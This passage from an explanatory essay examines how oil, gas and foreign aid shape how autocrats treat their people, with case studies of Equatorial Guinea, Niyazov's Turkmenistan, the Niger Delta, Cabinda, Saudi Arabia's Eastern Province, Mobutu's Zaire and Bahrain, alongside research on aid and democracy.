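Obiang, now 84, is running out of oil. The economy shrank by 5.8 percent in 2025, according to World Bank figures in Radio Macuto's *Recesión en Guinea Ecuatorial seguirá hasta 2027* (2026). Radio Macuto, which is hostile to Obiang, counts this as the seventh recession in a decade and reports that the bank expects the economy to keep shrinking until 2027. *Equatorial Guinea Oil Round Offers 24 Blocks as Output Falls* (Ncube, 2026) puts the contraction at 6.4 percent.

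If rulers treat people well when they need their taxes, Obiang's government should have a reason to invest in its people as the oil runs out. So far it has looked for more oil and gas money instead. It has offered companies 24 new areas to explore and proposed tax breaks for them (Radio Macuto, *Obiang malvende el sector petrolero de Guinea Ecuatorial*, 2026). It also hopes to tap a gas field that it shares with Cameroon (Ncube, *Equatorial Guinea Is Running Out of Gas and Looking Next Door*, 2026). A new oil contract can bring in money within a few years, much sooner than better schools would.

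The family is also tightening its control over what remains. In July 2026 Teodorín dropped a Chinese partner and chose a little-known Singapore trading firm to handle the state oil company's crude (Africa Intelligence, *Teodorin Obiang chooses unknown trader to sell state-owned GEPetrol's crude*, 2026). Construction of the new capital continues (Diarra, *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026*, 2026). The United States has barred Equatorial Guinea's citizens from entering since 2025, so they have one fewer place to go.

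### Niyazov's attack on hospitals and schools

Turkmenistan began from a much better position because the Soviet Union had left it with nearly universal schooling and free clinics even in the countryside. Niyazov took apart services that people already used. He had run the republic as Communist Party chief since 1985, and after independence in 1991 he controlled some of the world's largest gas reserves.

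In 2004 Niyazov dismissed about 15,000 nurses, orderlies and other health workers and replaced them with army conscripts. Some of the nurses picketed hospitals to ask for their jobs back, and at least one reportedly killed herself, according to IWPR's *Turkmen Nurses Devastated by Decree*. Niyazov also abolished free health care, and his government banned doctors from diagnosing infectious diseases, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's statement *International action needed on health in former Soviet Republic*.

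In February 2005, President Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan proposed closing the hospitals outside Ashgabat, the capital. "If people are ill, they can come to Ashgabat," he said, as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2005). About 90 percent of the population lived elsewhere, and the government restricted travel within the country. It is unclear how much of the plan he carried out. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States, later reported that he had closed every regional hospital, but accounts from early 2005 describe only a proposal, along with the closure of local clinics.

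Niyazov's spokesman said the aim was to guarantee good care when good doctors were scarce, RFE/RL reported at the time. Saving money is a more believable reason, but the savings were tiny compared with the money Niyazov controlled. If each of the 15,000 had earned 100 dollars a month, an illustrative figure, dismissing them all would have saved 18 million dollars a year. Global Witness, a group that investigates corruption, estimated in 2006 that Niyazov controlled more than 3 billion dollars abroad, over 160 times those savings, and that much of the money was at Deutsche Bank in Germany.

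Theft may still have played an indirect part. Most of the money from gas exports went into foreign and off-budget accounts that Niyazov controlled, according to International Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov*. The ordinary budget, which paid the nurses, could therefore run short even though the country had plenty of money. This explains why officials looked for cuts, but not the ban on diagnosing diseases, which saved little and made epidemics more dangerous for everyone, including the ruler. The ban makes more sense as an attempt to hide bad news.

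Niyazov's education policy is more consistent with fear. He cut school to nine years, and most university courses to two years of classes followed by two of work. His government declared foreign degrees invalid and gave more and more class time to ideology, above all to the *Ruhnama*, a book of moral and historical teachings published under his name. According to a secondhand report, he told another Central Asian president that uneducated people are easier to govern, which matches what he did. He didn't abolish schools, and he made even learner drivers pass a test on the *Ruhnama*, so he seems to have wanted people to learn obedience and little else.

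Early in 2006 Turkmenistan's president, Saparmurat Niyazov, stopped or reduced the pensions of more than 100,000 elderly people, about a third of all pensioners, and told their children to support them. Of all his policies, this one comes closest to the calculation in the formal models, in which a ruler spends nothing on people who can neither enrich nor endanger him. Pensioners produce little that a ruler can tax, and they seldom lead revolutions, so fear of them can't explain the cuts.

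### Free gas and a change of ruler

From 1993, President Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan gave people free gas, electricity, water and salt. No mass movement forced him to, so the policy is hard to explain if rulers share only under threat. It may have cost him little. Turkmenistan's export pipelines ran mainly through Russia, which limited how much gas it could sell, and gas that he couldn't export was cheap to give away. The Soviet state had also charged very little for these services, so people would have noticed a steep price increase at once.

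Niyazov died in December 2006. His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, was a dentist who had been health minister when the government dismissed the nurses. Within months he restored the pensions, the year of school and the five-year degrees that Niyazov had cut, and he later spent tens of millions of dollars on health care. He had the same gas and faced no greater threat from the public than Niyazov had. The cuts therefore owed much to Niyazov's own wishes, although a new ruler without much support of his own also had reason to win some goodwill cheaply.

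After gas prices collapsed and sales to Russia and Iran stopped, Berdimuhamedov restricted the free utilities and then abolished them from January 2019. No large revolt followed. The government still spent about 3.3 billion dollars on the first phase of Arkadag, a new city that bears Berdimuhamedov's honorary title and opened in 2023. His son Serdar had become president in 2022, but the father kept much of the power as head of the People's Council.

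Conditions under the two Berdimuhamedovs have been better than in Niyazov's last years, though the state does not provide welfare on the scale of the Gulf states. Kohán's *Divergent development outcomes in oil-rich developing countries* (2026), which compares six oil and gas states from 1991 to 2025, describes Turkmenistan as able to provide basic public services with an essentially unreformed economy.

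Turkmenistan's official figures are even less trustworthy than Equatorial Guinea's. The government never acknowledged a case of Covid. It announced a population of just over 7 million after its 2022 census, but a year earlier unnamed officials had told journalists that fewer than 3 million people were left in the country. If the lower number is roughly right, more than half of the population has gone and every official rate per person is wrong.

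### Cotton and passports

Every autumn, Turkmen officials send teachers, nurses and other public employees into the fields to pick cotton, even though the state is funded by gas and should have little need for their labor. The government sets production targets for each region, and local officials require schools, hospitals and offices to supply pickers. Employees have to pick or pay someone to take their place, and those who refuse risk losing their jobs. Farmers must sell the crop to the state at a price the state sets. Gaspar Matalaev, who documented the forced labor, spent three years in prison.

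Observers from the International Labour Organization found during the 2023 harvest that officials were still mobilizing public employees to pick cotton, and human rights groups reported more forced picking in 2024. The United States has banned imports of Turkmen cotton since 2018.

So Turkmenistan's rulers have wanted people's work, but only work that needs no schooling and can be forced with threats. The need for cotton pickers gives a ruler no reason to pay for longer education, and if he bought enough harvesting machines, he would no longer want even this work from his people. Like the migrants in the Gulf, the pickers are useful but have no bargaining power.

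The practice is also older than the gas income. Soviet officials sent students and office workers into the cotton fields across Central Asia, and neighboring Uzbekistan, where gas mattered far less to the state, continued this on a larger scale after independence. Uzbekistan had largely ended it by 2021, under a new president and after a years-long boycott by clothing companies. Gas income did not create the system in Turkmenistan, but it may have helped the country's rulers withstand similar pressure.

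Turkmenistan also stops many people from leaving. Niyazov's government required exit visas, another practice kept from the Soviet period, until 2004. The state has also kept blacklists of people who may not travel. In 2018 border officers began taking passengers, many of them under 40, off international flights without giving a reason. In 2022 Turkey ended visa-free entry for Turkmen citizens at the Turkmen government's request.

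Turkmenistan's government has restricted emigration, although a ruler who saw his people only as an expense would let them leave. Emigrants no longer need clinics or subsidized bread from the state, and those who worked in Turkey sent money home. The government gave up these benefits for other things it wanted, probably including conscripts, cheap labor and a population large enough to be proud of. It also had reason to fear people it could not reach, because Turkmen workers in Istanbul began protesting against it in 2020. Its consulates have often refused to renew the passports of citizens abroad, who must then go home or stay without valid papers.

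## The Niger Delta and other regions that produce the oil

Oil-funded governments need little from most of their citizens, but they need companies to be able to drill on the land of people who live above the oil and run pipelines past their villages, and they need those people to leave the equipment alone. The government still doesn't need their taxes, and workers from elsewhere can do most of the jobs. If soldiers can secure the land and keep the residents quiet, the government gains little by keeping the residents' water clean. People in a producing region can therefore fare worse than people elsewhere in the country, who don't live among oil spills.

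The best-known example is the Niger Delta in southern Nigeria, where Shell found oil at Oloibiri in 1956. The region's nine oil-producing states have about 28 million people, according to *Exposure to oil pollution and maternal outcomes*. Soldiers ruled Nigeria for most of the years from 1966 to 1999, and elected presidents have governed it since. Abuse and neglect in the delta continued under both, so autocracy alone can't explain them.

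### Who owns the oil

At independence in 1960, Nigeria returned half of its mineral rents and royalties to the region that produced them. The Eastern Region, which had much of the oil, tried to secede as Biafra in 1967 and lost the war that followed. A 1969 decree gave the federal government ownership of all petroleum, and a 1978 decree put land under the control of state governors. A farmer with an oil well in his field could claim compensation for his crops and buildings but had no right to the oil.

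The central government also cut the producers' share. The last column of the table shows the effect on a hypothetical region that has 10 percent of the population and produces all the oil. The region first receives the producers' share of 100 million dollars, and the government then divides the rest equally among everyone in the country.

| From | Producers' share | Invented region's income |
|---|---|---|
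| 1960 | 50% | $55.0 million |
| 1975 | 20% | $28.0 million |
| 1982 | 1.5% | $11.4 million |
| 1992 | 3% | $12.7 million |
| 2000 | 13% | $21.7 million |

Every cut in the producing regions' share of oil revenue leaves more for the other 90 percent of the population. A military ruler can therefore cut that share to please his supporters, and an elected president can keep it low to please most voters. The peoples of the delta are minorities in Nigeria. The Ogoni, who live east of Port Harcourt, numbered about half a million in the early 1990s, in a country of roughly 100 million.

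Ruling by force was also easier for Nigeria's elites than governing well. *Ending the Niger Delta's Oil Wars* describes how they could use soldiers to protect their privileges for long periods without building effective public institutions.

The increase to 13 percent, which the 1999 constitution guaranteed as a minimum, went to state governments rather than to residents. In 2012 a London court jailed James Ibori, who governed Delta State from 1999 to 2007, for fraud and money laundering. Returning money to a producing region can give its governor the same opportunities as a national ruler.

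### The Ogoni protests

In 1990 Ogoni leaders demanded political autonomy and a fair share of the income from their oil. In January 1993 the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People, whose best-known leader was the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, held protests that it estimated drew about 300,000 people. Shell stopped production in Ogoniland that year.

The military government sent a special task force, whose soldiers raided villages and killed and raped residents. In May 1994 a mob murdered four Ogoni chiefs who had fallen out with Saro-Wiwa. Soldiers had kept Saro-Wiwa away from the area that day, but the government charged him over the murders. A special tribunal whose verdicts could not be appealed convicted him and eight other men, and the government hanged all nine on November 10, 1995. President Bola Tinubu pardoned them in June 2025, but their supporters criticized the pardon because it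 implied they were guilty.

The Ogoni had stopped oil production on their land without weapons, yet the government did not pay them or share power with them. This was partly because the government could do without their oil, which Shell put at about 28,000 barrels a day, or 3 percent of its Nigerian production. A generous settlement might also have encouraged larger groups in the delta to make the same demands, and meeting those would have cost far more than the lost oil.

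### Odi under an elected president

Olusegun Obasanjo became Nigeria's elected president in May 1999. That November an armed gang killed 12 police officers near Odi, a town in Bayelsa State. The army attacked the town on November 20 and left little standing besides a bank, a church and a health center. A Nigerian environmental group counted 2,483 dead. Human Rights Watch, which visited soon afterward, did not confirm that number but considered several hundred deaths plausible.

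The attack looks more like collective punishment than a search for the gang, since soldiers could have searched without burning a town. It came less than a year after young activists from the Ijaw, the delta's largest ethnic group, had told oil companies to leave their land. Elections did not protect the people of Odi in 1999, but they were later able to get some redress under civilian rule. In 2013 a federal court awarded them 37.6 billion naira, and the government settled for 15 billion.

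### Fighters who could stop the oil

Armed groups eventually did far more damage to oil revenue than the Ogoni had. The Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta (MEND) took its first foreign hostages in January 2006 and then attacked Shell's facilities. *The Forgotten R* (Asuni 2010) reports that oil production fell by about half. *The Presidential Amnesty Programme of 2009 and Nigerian Oil Production* (Walls and During 2020) cites a lower estimate of losses, just over 650,000 barrels a day from 2006 to 2009. Even that was about 23 times what Shell had produced in Ogoniland.

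In June 2008 fighters in speedboats reached Shell's Bonga vessel, 120 kilometers out at sea, and showed that offshore oil was vulnerable too. According to Sweetcrude Reports' *Delta militants slashed oil output by 40% in violent campaign*, the raid pushed the government to speed up plans for an amnesty.

President Umaru Yar'Adua announced the amnesty in 2009. Fighters who gave up their weapons received a pardon, the promise of training and a monthly stipend. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by the US Congress, reported that 20,192 former militants registered for payments of 430 dollars a month. These stipends came to about 104 million dollars a year. At an illustrative price of 65 dollars a barrel, the 650,000 barrels lost each day would be worth about 42 million dollars, so a year of stipends cost about as much as two and a half days of lost oil. The amnesty was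 still cheap compared with the lost oil after allowing for the government's spending on training and deals with commanders, and for the share of the oil's value it would not have kept.

The government wanted to restore oil production, and it paid the people who could interrupt it. The first group of fighters made up about one in 1,400 residents of the oil-producing states. Stipends also suited this bargain better than clinics, because the government can stop paying a man who returns to blowing up pipelines, but it can't easily keep him from using a clinic that serves his whole village.

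For *Delta boys*, Rexer and Hvinden (2020) collected data on where militant commanders operated, whom they were allied with and how they made money. After the deal, violent attacks on the oil industry fell sharply, but the black market in stolen oil kept growing. They argue that this happened because neither side could fully trust the other to keep a bargain or know how much the other would accept. A commander who doubts that the payments will last has reason to keep an income of his own, and stealing oil provides one and provokes the army less than bombing does.

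The bargain came under strain when oil prices fell. The Conversation's *How amnesty efforts in the Niger Delta triggered new violence* reports that the government suspended the stipends in May 2015. It stopped them again in February 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Nigeria resumes payments to ex-militants in oil-rich Niger Delta*. That year a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, led a wave of pipeline attacks that cut Nigeria's oil output to its lowest level in 30 years. The government resumed the payments. Campbell, an Africa specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that it later released another 30 billion naira, about 98 million dollars.

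This sequence suggests that the threat to oil kept the money flowing, though other things changed at the same time. Goodluck Jonathan, a president from the delta who had made its problems a priority, lost the 2015 election. Prosecutors then brought corruption charges against Government Ekpemupolo, a former MEND commander better known as Tompolo. The Avengers also had wider complaints about poverty and exclusion, which stipends for earlier fighters did not address.

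In 2022 the state oil company hired a firm linked to Tompolo, who had gained influence by threatening the oil supply, to guard pipelines. Early reports put the contract at about 48 billion naira a year, according to allAfrica's *N2.7 Trillion Pipeline Surveillance Claim* (2026), or roughly 110 million dollars at the official 2022 exchange rate.

Researchers disagree about whether the amnesty was good for the delta. *The civilianisation of ex-combatants of the Niger Delta* quotes the critic Surulola Eke, who called it "cash for peace" and argued that it made violence more attractive to anyone who wanted a share of the country's wealth. But the paper, which draws on interviews with former fighters and visits to their training centers, concludes that the program helped to bring peace. Both could be right, since the payments may have kept one group of fighters quiet while showing younger men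 that violence could get them paid too.

The scale of the attacks after 2006 explains why Nigeria negotiated when it did better than its need for foreign companies to extract its oil, which is the reason Saroka suggests. Nigeria needed those companies just as much when it hanged the Ogoni leaders and destroyed Odi.

Nigeria has also tried to make whole communities responsible for the pipelines. A 2021 law requires oil companies to pay 3 percent of their yearly operating costs into trusts for nearby communities. If sabotage damages a company's equipment, the community loses money from its trust to cover the repairs. This gives residents a reason to restrain saboteurs, but they can also lose money for a clinic because of an attack they had no part in.

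*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) suggests that a government can prevent conflict by transferring a large part of the oil wealth, but can trigger it by transferring only a small part. It also suggests that paying people directly prevents conflict more effectively than paying local governments. Nigeria has mostly paid governors and fighters, and has given ordinary residents little money directly.

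### Polluted water and infant deaths

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published a survey of Ogoniland in 2011, 18 years after Shell stopped producing there. Oil had contaminated the drinking water of at least ten communities. In one of them, Nisisioken Ogale, families drank from wells containing benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the level the World Health Organization considers acceptable. An 8-centimeter layer of refined oil lay on the groundwater. The site was near a pipeline owned by the state oil company, and UNEP heard that the oil came from a spill more than six years earlier. The state was therefore a likely polluter as well as the regulator. According to IISD's *UNEP Releases Results and Recommendations of Ogoniland Oil Assessment* (2011), UNEP expected a full recovery to take 25 to 30 years.

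Bruederle and Hodler (2019), in *Effect of oil spills on infant mortality in Nigeria*, studied deaths linked to spills, which surveys of contaminated wells can't count. They compared siblings because polluted villages may also be poorer or more violent than clean ones, which would make a simple comparison of their death rates misleading. They matched 5,296 recorded spills with a national household survey and selected 2,744 mothers who lived within 10 kilometers of a spill. They then compared children these mothers conceived before the first recorded spill nearby with siblings conceived after it.

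A spill roughly doubled the risk that children conceived afterward would die in their first month, adding 38.3 deaths per 1,000, compared with an average of 37.1 across the whole sample. The increase was similar for boys and girls and for richer and poorer families. It was larger in places away from armed conflict, so violence around the pipelines doesn't seem to explain it. Bruederle and Hodler calculated that spills killed about 16,000 newborns across Nigeria in 2012.

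That total is far less certain than the finding that spills kill newborns. The statistical margin of error runs from about 9 to 68 extra deaths per 1,000, or about 4,000 to 29,000 deaths in 2012. The increase in deaths over the whole first year was not statistically significant. Newborn deaths also did not clearly rise when the spill happened during pregnancy, which is puzzling if oil harms the fetus, although these mothers had less time to absorb the oil before giving birth.

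The effect was smaller inside the Niger Delta, at 33 extra deaths per 1,000 compared with 53 elsewhere. Bruederle and Hodler suggest this is because the delta has had more spills over a longer period. Many of the older siblings there had probably been exposed to oil too, which would make the harm look smaller than it was. Unrecorded spills would also lower the estimates for the whole country.

The dispute over who causes the spills matters because companies can avoid paying compensation for sabotage. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Black Market Crude*, sabotage accounted for 77 percent of the 2,057 spills from 2015 to 2017. Bruederle and Hodler did not use the recorded causes because there is evidence that companies misreport them. The true share may be lower, but theft and bombing clearly cause many spills. So the attacks that gave militants power over the government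 also poisoned the militants' neighbors, who did not receive the stipends.

### Cleanup, lawsuits and Shell's exit

The federal government launched a cleanup of Ogoniland in 2016. HYPREP, the agency in charge, had received about 360 million dollars by 2023. In October 2026 a committee of Nigeria's House of Representatives ordered HYPREP officials to answer audit queries covering 400 billion naira, including 986 million naira paid to consultants with no evidence that they did any work (THISDAY's *Ogoni* (2026)). Audit queries don't prove theft, but HYPREP had also failed to submit audited accounts for 2017 to 2021. The agency does have some results, including 560 hectares of restored mangrove forest (allAfrica's *Hyprep Restores 560 Hectares of Ogoni Wetlands, Expands Climate Resilience Drive* (2026)).

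The government now wants to produce oil in Ogoniland again, and the company Dutchford has reportedly won the rights to one of the area's oil fields. Officials say production will resume only with the communities' consent. In August 2026, 51 civic groups demanded that the government clean up first, pointing to a disused well in Kpean village that had leaked oil onto farmland and into streams a year earlier (allAfrica's *Ogoniland* (2026)). The Ogoni still have some bargaining power because the government wants the oil under their land. This may partly explain why they got a large cleanup program while most of the delta did not, though the hangings had also made Ogoniland famous abroad.

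Neighboring Bayelsa has no comparable program, although a commission estimated in 2023 that cleaning up the state would cost 12 billion dollars. Shell sold its onshore business to Renaissance, a group of mostly Nigerian companies, in March 2025. King Bubaraye Dakolo, a traditional ruler in Bayelsa, sued to stop Shell from leaving before it had cleaned up. A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 as premature and, in part, filed too late, and Dakolo's lawyer promised to appeal. Shell blamed most of the pollution on theft and sabotage (Modern Ghana's *Nigerian court dismisses suit challenging Shell's divestment*).

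Some communities have done better by suing in England. Shell agreed in 2015 to pay 55 million pounds to the Ogoni town of Bodo over two spills. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court let two other communities, Ogale and Bille, sue Shell in London. The Bille trial is due to start in May 2027. The communities' lawyers say the High Court has ruled that residents need not identify every spill that contributed to the damage, and will examine whether Shell's witnesses gave misleading evidence earlier in the case (allAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026)). Shell argues that "endemic oil theft" caused most of the destruction (Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*).

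These lawsuits let residents put pressure on an oil company without breaking its pipelines. But they depend on the company having a parent in a country with independent courts, so residents may find it harder to sue over future spills now that Nigerian companies own the wells.

The federal government still reacts quickly when it thinks the oil is in danger. In March 2025 Tinubu declared emergency rule in Rivers State, which includes Ogoniland, and suspended its elected governor and legislature for six months. A political feud had paralyzed the state, but he also cited attacks on pipelines.

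### Other regions that produce the oil

Oil in minority regions has led to war in other countries too. In *No Extraction Without Representation*, Hunziker and Cederman (2017) used data on sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil collects. Governments can influence where companies drill but not where these basins lie, so the data help separate the effect of oil from the effect of bad government. Hunziker and Cederman found that oil greatly raised the risk of separatist war, especially where people lived near it and where they belonged to an ethnic minority. It did not seem to raise the risk of wars for control of the national government. The method could still mislead if basins affect war in another way, for example because many lie under remote lowlands or coasts.

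Eibl and Hertog found that separatist threats don't lead rulers to expand national welfare, which is bad for people in producing regions. Most of the delta's militants wanted control of the oil money rather than independence, but the government treated them much like separatists. It used force first and then paid the people who could hurt it.

Cabinda, a small Angolan province cut off from the rest of the country by a strip of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, produced more than half of Angola's oil for many years. Separatists have fought there since before Angola became independent in 1975. Most of the wells are offshore, and Chevron runs its operations from a fenced compound, so the fighters could kidnap workers but do little to reduce output. After Angola's wider civil war ended in 2002, the army sent in a large force, and Human Rights Watch documented killings, rape and torture of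 civilians. In 2006 the government signed a peace agreement with one faction and gave its leader a post, but other factions kept fighting. Cabinda's separatists never won payments on the scale of Nigeria's amnesty, which is what we would expect if payment depends on whether fighters can stop the oil.

The Eastern Province of Saudi Arabia fits this explanation less well. It has nearly all of the country's oil and most of its Shiite minority, who face discrimination in religion and government employment. In November 1979, months after the Iranian revolution, Shiites in and around Qatif held banned religious processions and protested against the monarchy. The National Guard killed about 20 people. The government then spent money on hospitals, schools and sewers in the area, although the protesters had not stopped oil production. The government had reason to fear a movement with links to revolutionary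 Iran, and as Saudi citizens the Shiites also had access to the national welfare system.

The state still used force against them when they protested again, despite the better services. Security forces killed around 20 people in the province between 2011 and 2013. In 2017, after months of fighting with gunmen in Awamiyah, a center of the protests, the authorities demolished the town's old quarter. Saudi Arabia executed 81 men on one day in March 2022. According to the United Nations human rights chief, 41 of them were Shiites who had taken part in the earlier protests.

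## Rulers paid or protected by foreign governments

Foreign aid, like oil, gives a government money that it doesn't have to raise from its own people. In the late 1980s aid covered two-thirds of Burkina Faso's budget, according to *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005). Aid is also easy to steal. Between 1991 and 1995, schools in Uganda received on average 13 percent of the grants meant for them.

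Companies that buy oil rarely care how the seller spends the money, but a patron may care a great deal. It can attach conditions, run clinics itself, or withdraw its support. Suppose a donor spends 50 million dollars on vaccinating children. If the ruler would have bought the vaccines anyway, the aid frees 50 million dollars of his own money for bodyguards. Otherwise, the children get vaccines and he gets nothing extra to spend. Economists call aid fungible when it frees up a ruler's money in this way. Aid should help a dictator much as oil does if most of it is fungible, and much less if it isn't.

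### The dispute over aid and dictatorship

Djankov and colleagues compared changes in democracy over five-year periods in 108 countries that received aid between 1960 and 1999. Donors may send more money to countries whose governments are getting worse, which would make aid look harmful even if it wasn't, so the researchers used only the part of aid that they could predict from a country's income, population and strategic importance to donors. Countries at the 75th percentile of aid, such as Bolivia and Senegal, lost between 0.6 and 1 point on a ten-point democracy index over five years, while countries at the 75th percentile of oil income lost 0.02 points. The researchers concluded that aid harms democracy more than oil does.

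That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most countries that receive aid have little oil to sell. The long-run estimates imply that a dollar of aid does about six times as much harm to democracy as a dollar of oil income. By these estimates, aid averaging 1.9 percent of GDP over four decades would turn a typical recipient into a complete autocracy, while oil income would have to average 12.2 percent to do the same. The figure for aid is hard to believe, because Mali received aid averaging 7.1 percent of GDP from 1970 to 1999 and still became a democracy in 1992.

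Djankov and colleagues suspected that rulers who depend on aid have less reason to answer to taxpayers, but they did not test this. In the experiment in Ghana and Uganda, people were about as willing to hold leaders to account for aid as for taxes, which gives the idea little support.

In 2012 the political scientist Faisal Ahmed argued that remittances, the money migrants send home, help autocrats the way foreign aid does. Families who use this money to pay for school and medicine need less from the state, so the government can cut those services and spend the savings on its supporters. Ahmed reported that aid and remittances together made autocratic governments less likely to lose power.

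In *Aid is Not Oil*, Bermeo (2016) reanalyzed Ahmed's data and found serious problems. On Ahmed's scale of autocracy, the step between the two most autocratic scores was more than 200 times as large as the step between the two most democratic ones. The method also dropped every country whose government never changed, and those are the countries where aid might have helped rulers most. After correcting for this, Bermeo found no sign that aid kept autocratic governments in power during or after the Cold War.

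Bermeo's own theory starts from what the donor wants. Suppose a ruler would sell a favor, such as a vote at the United Nations, for $20 million in cash or $30 million worth of clinics run by the donor. A donor that doesn't care what happens inside the country pays cash. A democratic donor may dislike helping a dictator stay in power. If it judges that each dollar of cash does more than 50 cents' worth of harm in this way, it will build the clinics instead, because the harm would outweigh the $10 million it saves by paying cash.

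The end of the Cold War gave donors less reason to pay rulers in cash, because most poor countries had fewer favors worth buying and donors cared more about democracy. But each additional clinic is worth less to the ruler than the last, so a donor that needs a very large favor will probably still pay for part of it in cash.

To test this, Bermeo examined 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010 and recorded each time a country's democracy score rose by at least three points in a year on a scale from −10 to 10. Up to 1990, countries that received more aid per person had fewer such improvements. Doubling the aid lowered the yearly chance of an improvement modestly, from about 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent. From 1993 on, aid was no longer associated with less democratic change, but oil still was.

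After the Cold War, more economic aid still went with much less democratic change, but only among the five countries that received the most American military aid each year. This fits the theory, but the finding rests on at most 90 yearly observations. At the average rate, those would include only about four democratic improvements.

The two studies contradict each other, because Djankov and colleagues reported that their result also held for 1989 to 1999 alone. Bermeo could not explain the contradiction, since the files needed to repeat their analysis were unavailable. Bermeo's result is more convincing because it covers many more years after the Cold War and held when each country was compared only with its own past. The same change appeared in the data of another scholar, Kevin Morrison, who had concluded that aid and oil work alike.

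### Mobutu's Zaire

Brookings' *Aid is not oil* notes that Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997, is a standard example of a dictator whom aid kept in office. His main patrons, the United States, France and Belgium, wanted an ally against the Soviet Union and, from 1975, against the Marxist government of neighboring Angola. In the 1980s the CIA used an air base at Kamina, in the south of the country, to send weapons to Angolan rebels. In return for his support, Mobutu received hundreds of millions of dollars a year in aid, according to Bermeo. He didn't need healthy or educated citizens to provide that support.

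His patrons also sent soldiers. In March 1977 exiles based in Angola invaded the copper-mining province of Shaba, and Mobutu's army fought badly. France flew in about 1,500 Moroccan troops, who helped push the invaders back. When the exiles returned in May 1978 and took the mining town of Kolwezi, French and Belgian paratroopers drove them out. A ruler without foreign troops to defend him might have had to pay his army properly or win over the people of Shaba. Mobutu instead favored a presidential guard recruited largely from his own ethnic group.

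Mobutu also drew rent from Zaire's copper, but its price collapsed in the mid-1970s, and he then depended more on foreign lenders. In 1978, the IMF sent a German banker, Erwin Blumenthal, to help run Zaire's central bank. Blumenthal left the next year and later warned that corruption left creditors no prospect of being repaid, but the IMF kept lending.

The state did little for the population. Churches ran most of the schools and many of the clinics. The United States, which was helping to keep Mobutu in power, also paid for some of the health care he neglected. In 1981 USAID, its aid agency, began to fund a rural health project under a Protestant church organization. The project eventually supported about 100 of the country's 306 health zones. Mobutu was unlikely to have paid for this care himself, so the project probably freed little money for him to spend elsewhere.

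When the Cold War ended, Mobutu's patrons no longer needed him. In April 1990 he promised to allow other political parties. Weeks later his security forces killed students at the university in Lubumbashi, and Belgium suspended its aid after he refused an international investigation. The US Congress ended direct aid to his government that November. In August 1992 a national conference elected one of his leading opponents, Étienne Tshisekedi, as prime minister.

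Losing his patrons pushed Mobutu to bargain but did not make him keep the bargain. He dismissed Tshisekedi and went on ruling with diamond money, newly printed banknotes and his presidential guard. He fled in May 1997, when rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda were about to take the capital. The American health project had ended in 1991, after unpaid soldiers looted Kinshasa, so the clinics lost their patrons' funding almost six years before Mobutu lost power.

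### What follows a sudden loss of money

Elsewhere, the loss of foreign money was followed by different political outcomes. *The Political Transfer Problem* (Ahmed, Schwab and Werker, 2020) studied three groups of countries that benefited indirectly from high oil prices between 1973 and 1985. Latin American governments borrowed oil exporters' savings, Eastern European governments bought cheap Soviet oil, and Muslim countries without oil received aid from the Gulf. Much of this money disappeared after prices fell. Latin America and Eastern Europe became more democratic, while the Muslim countries on average did not and had more civil wars.

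Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a country's institutions force whoever wins power to share government money. Suppose two groups of equal size compete for a government budget of 10 billion dollars. If the winner can keep 9 billion, winning is worth 8 billion more than losing. If the winner can keep only 5.5 billion, winning is worth 1 billion more, and few would fight a war for it. A ruler with a lot of foreign money can pay for an army so strong that nobody attacks. When that money shrinks, his opponents have a better chance of winning, and they are more likely to use violence in countries where the winner keeps nearly everything.

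The argument is plausible, but the three groups differed in many ways besides their institutions. Eastern Europe's rulers lost cheap oil at about the same time as the Soviet Union became unwilling to keep them in power by force. The study controls for the end of the Cold War, but it's hard to separate the effects of two changes that came so close together.

A broader study of 139 countries by Richard Nielsen and colleagues (2011) found that armed conflict was more likely to begin after a sharp fall in aid. One possible reason is that a government that was paying its opponents to stay peaceful can no longer promise to keep paying.

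### Protection by foreign soldiers

The political scientist Sean Yom argues in *From Resilience to Revolution* (2016) that foreign backing lets rulers avoid bargaining with their own people, which leaves the rulers weaker later. Yom compares Kuwait, Iran and Jordan. Kuwait's ruling family got little British help against the merchants who demanded a share of power in 1938, so it had to build a broad alliance at home. In Iran, the United States and Britain helped overthrow the elected prime minister in 1953, and American support then allowed the shah to crush groups he might otherwise have had to win over. Few of those groups defended him in 1978. Jordan falls in between. British and then American money let its kings rely on a narrower group of supporters and exclude many Palestinians, but the monarchy survived a civil war in 1970.

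Three countries are a small basis for such a theory, and Kuwait had far more oil per person to share than Iran did. Foreign armies also rescued Kuwait's ruling family in 1991, after Iraq had driven it out. But the family still had to bargain, and in exile in October 1990 it promised opposition leaders that it would restore the constitution, partly because it needed to show foreign governments that Kuwaitis wanted the family back. Kuwait elected a new parliament in 1992.

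Yom's argument also fits Bahrain in 2011. On March 13, while protesters still held the roundabout in the capital, Crown Prince Salman offered talks on a parliament with full powers and fairer electoral districts. The Saudi and Emirati forces arrived the next day, and the talks did not take place. They might have failed anyway, because the opposition had set its own conditions, but once help arrived the ruling family no longer needed the talks to succeed.

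The king's commission of inquiry later counted 35 deaths between mid-February and mid-April, five of them from torture. The authorities had arrested almost 3,000 people. The commission found no evidence that the troops from neighboring countries had abused anyone. They guarded important sites, which freed Bahraini forces to deal with the protesters, and their presence showed that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall.

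Many of Bahrain's own police were foreigners too. The ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are Shiite, so the government has largely kept Shiites out of the security forces and recruited Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Syria, Jordan and Yemen. Al Jazeera reported in July 2011 that Bahrain had brought in at least 2,500 former Pakistani servicemen in the preceding months. These recruits have no relatives among the protesters, and they could lose their jobs and homes if the ruler fell. Hiring them also means the ruler needs fewer of his own people to serve in his forces.

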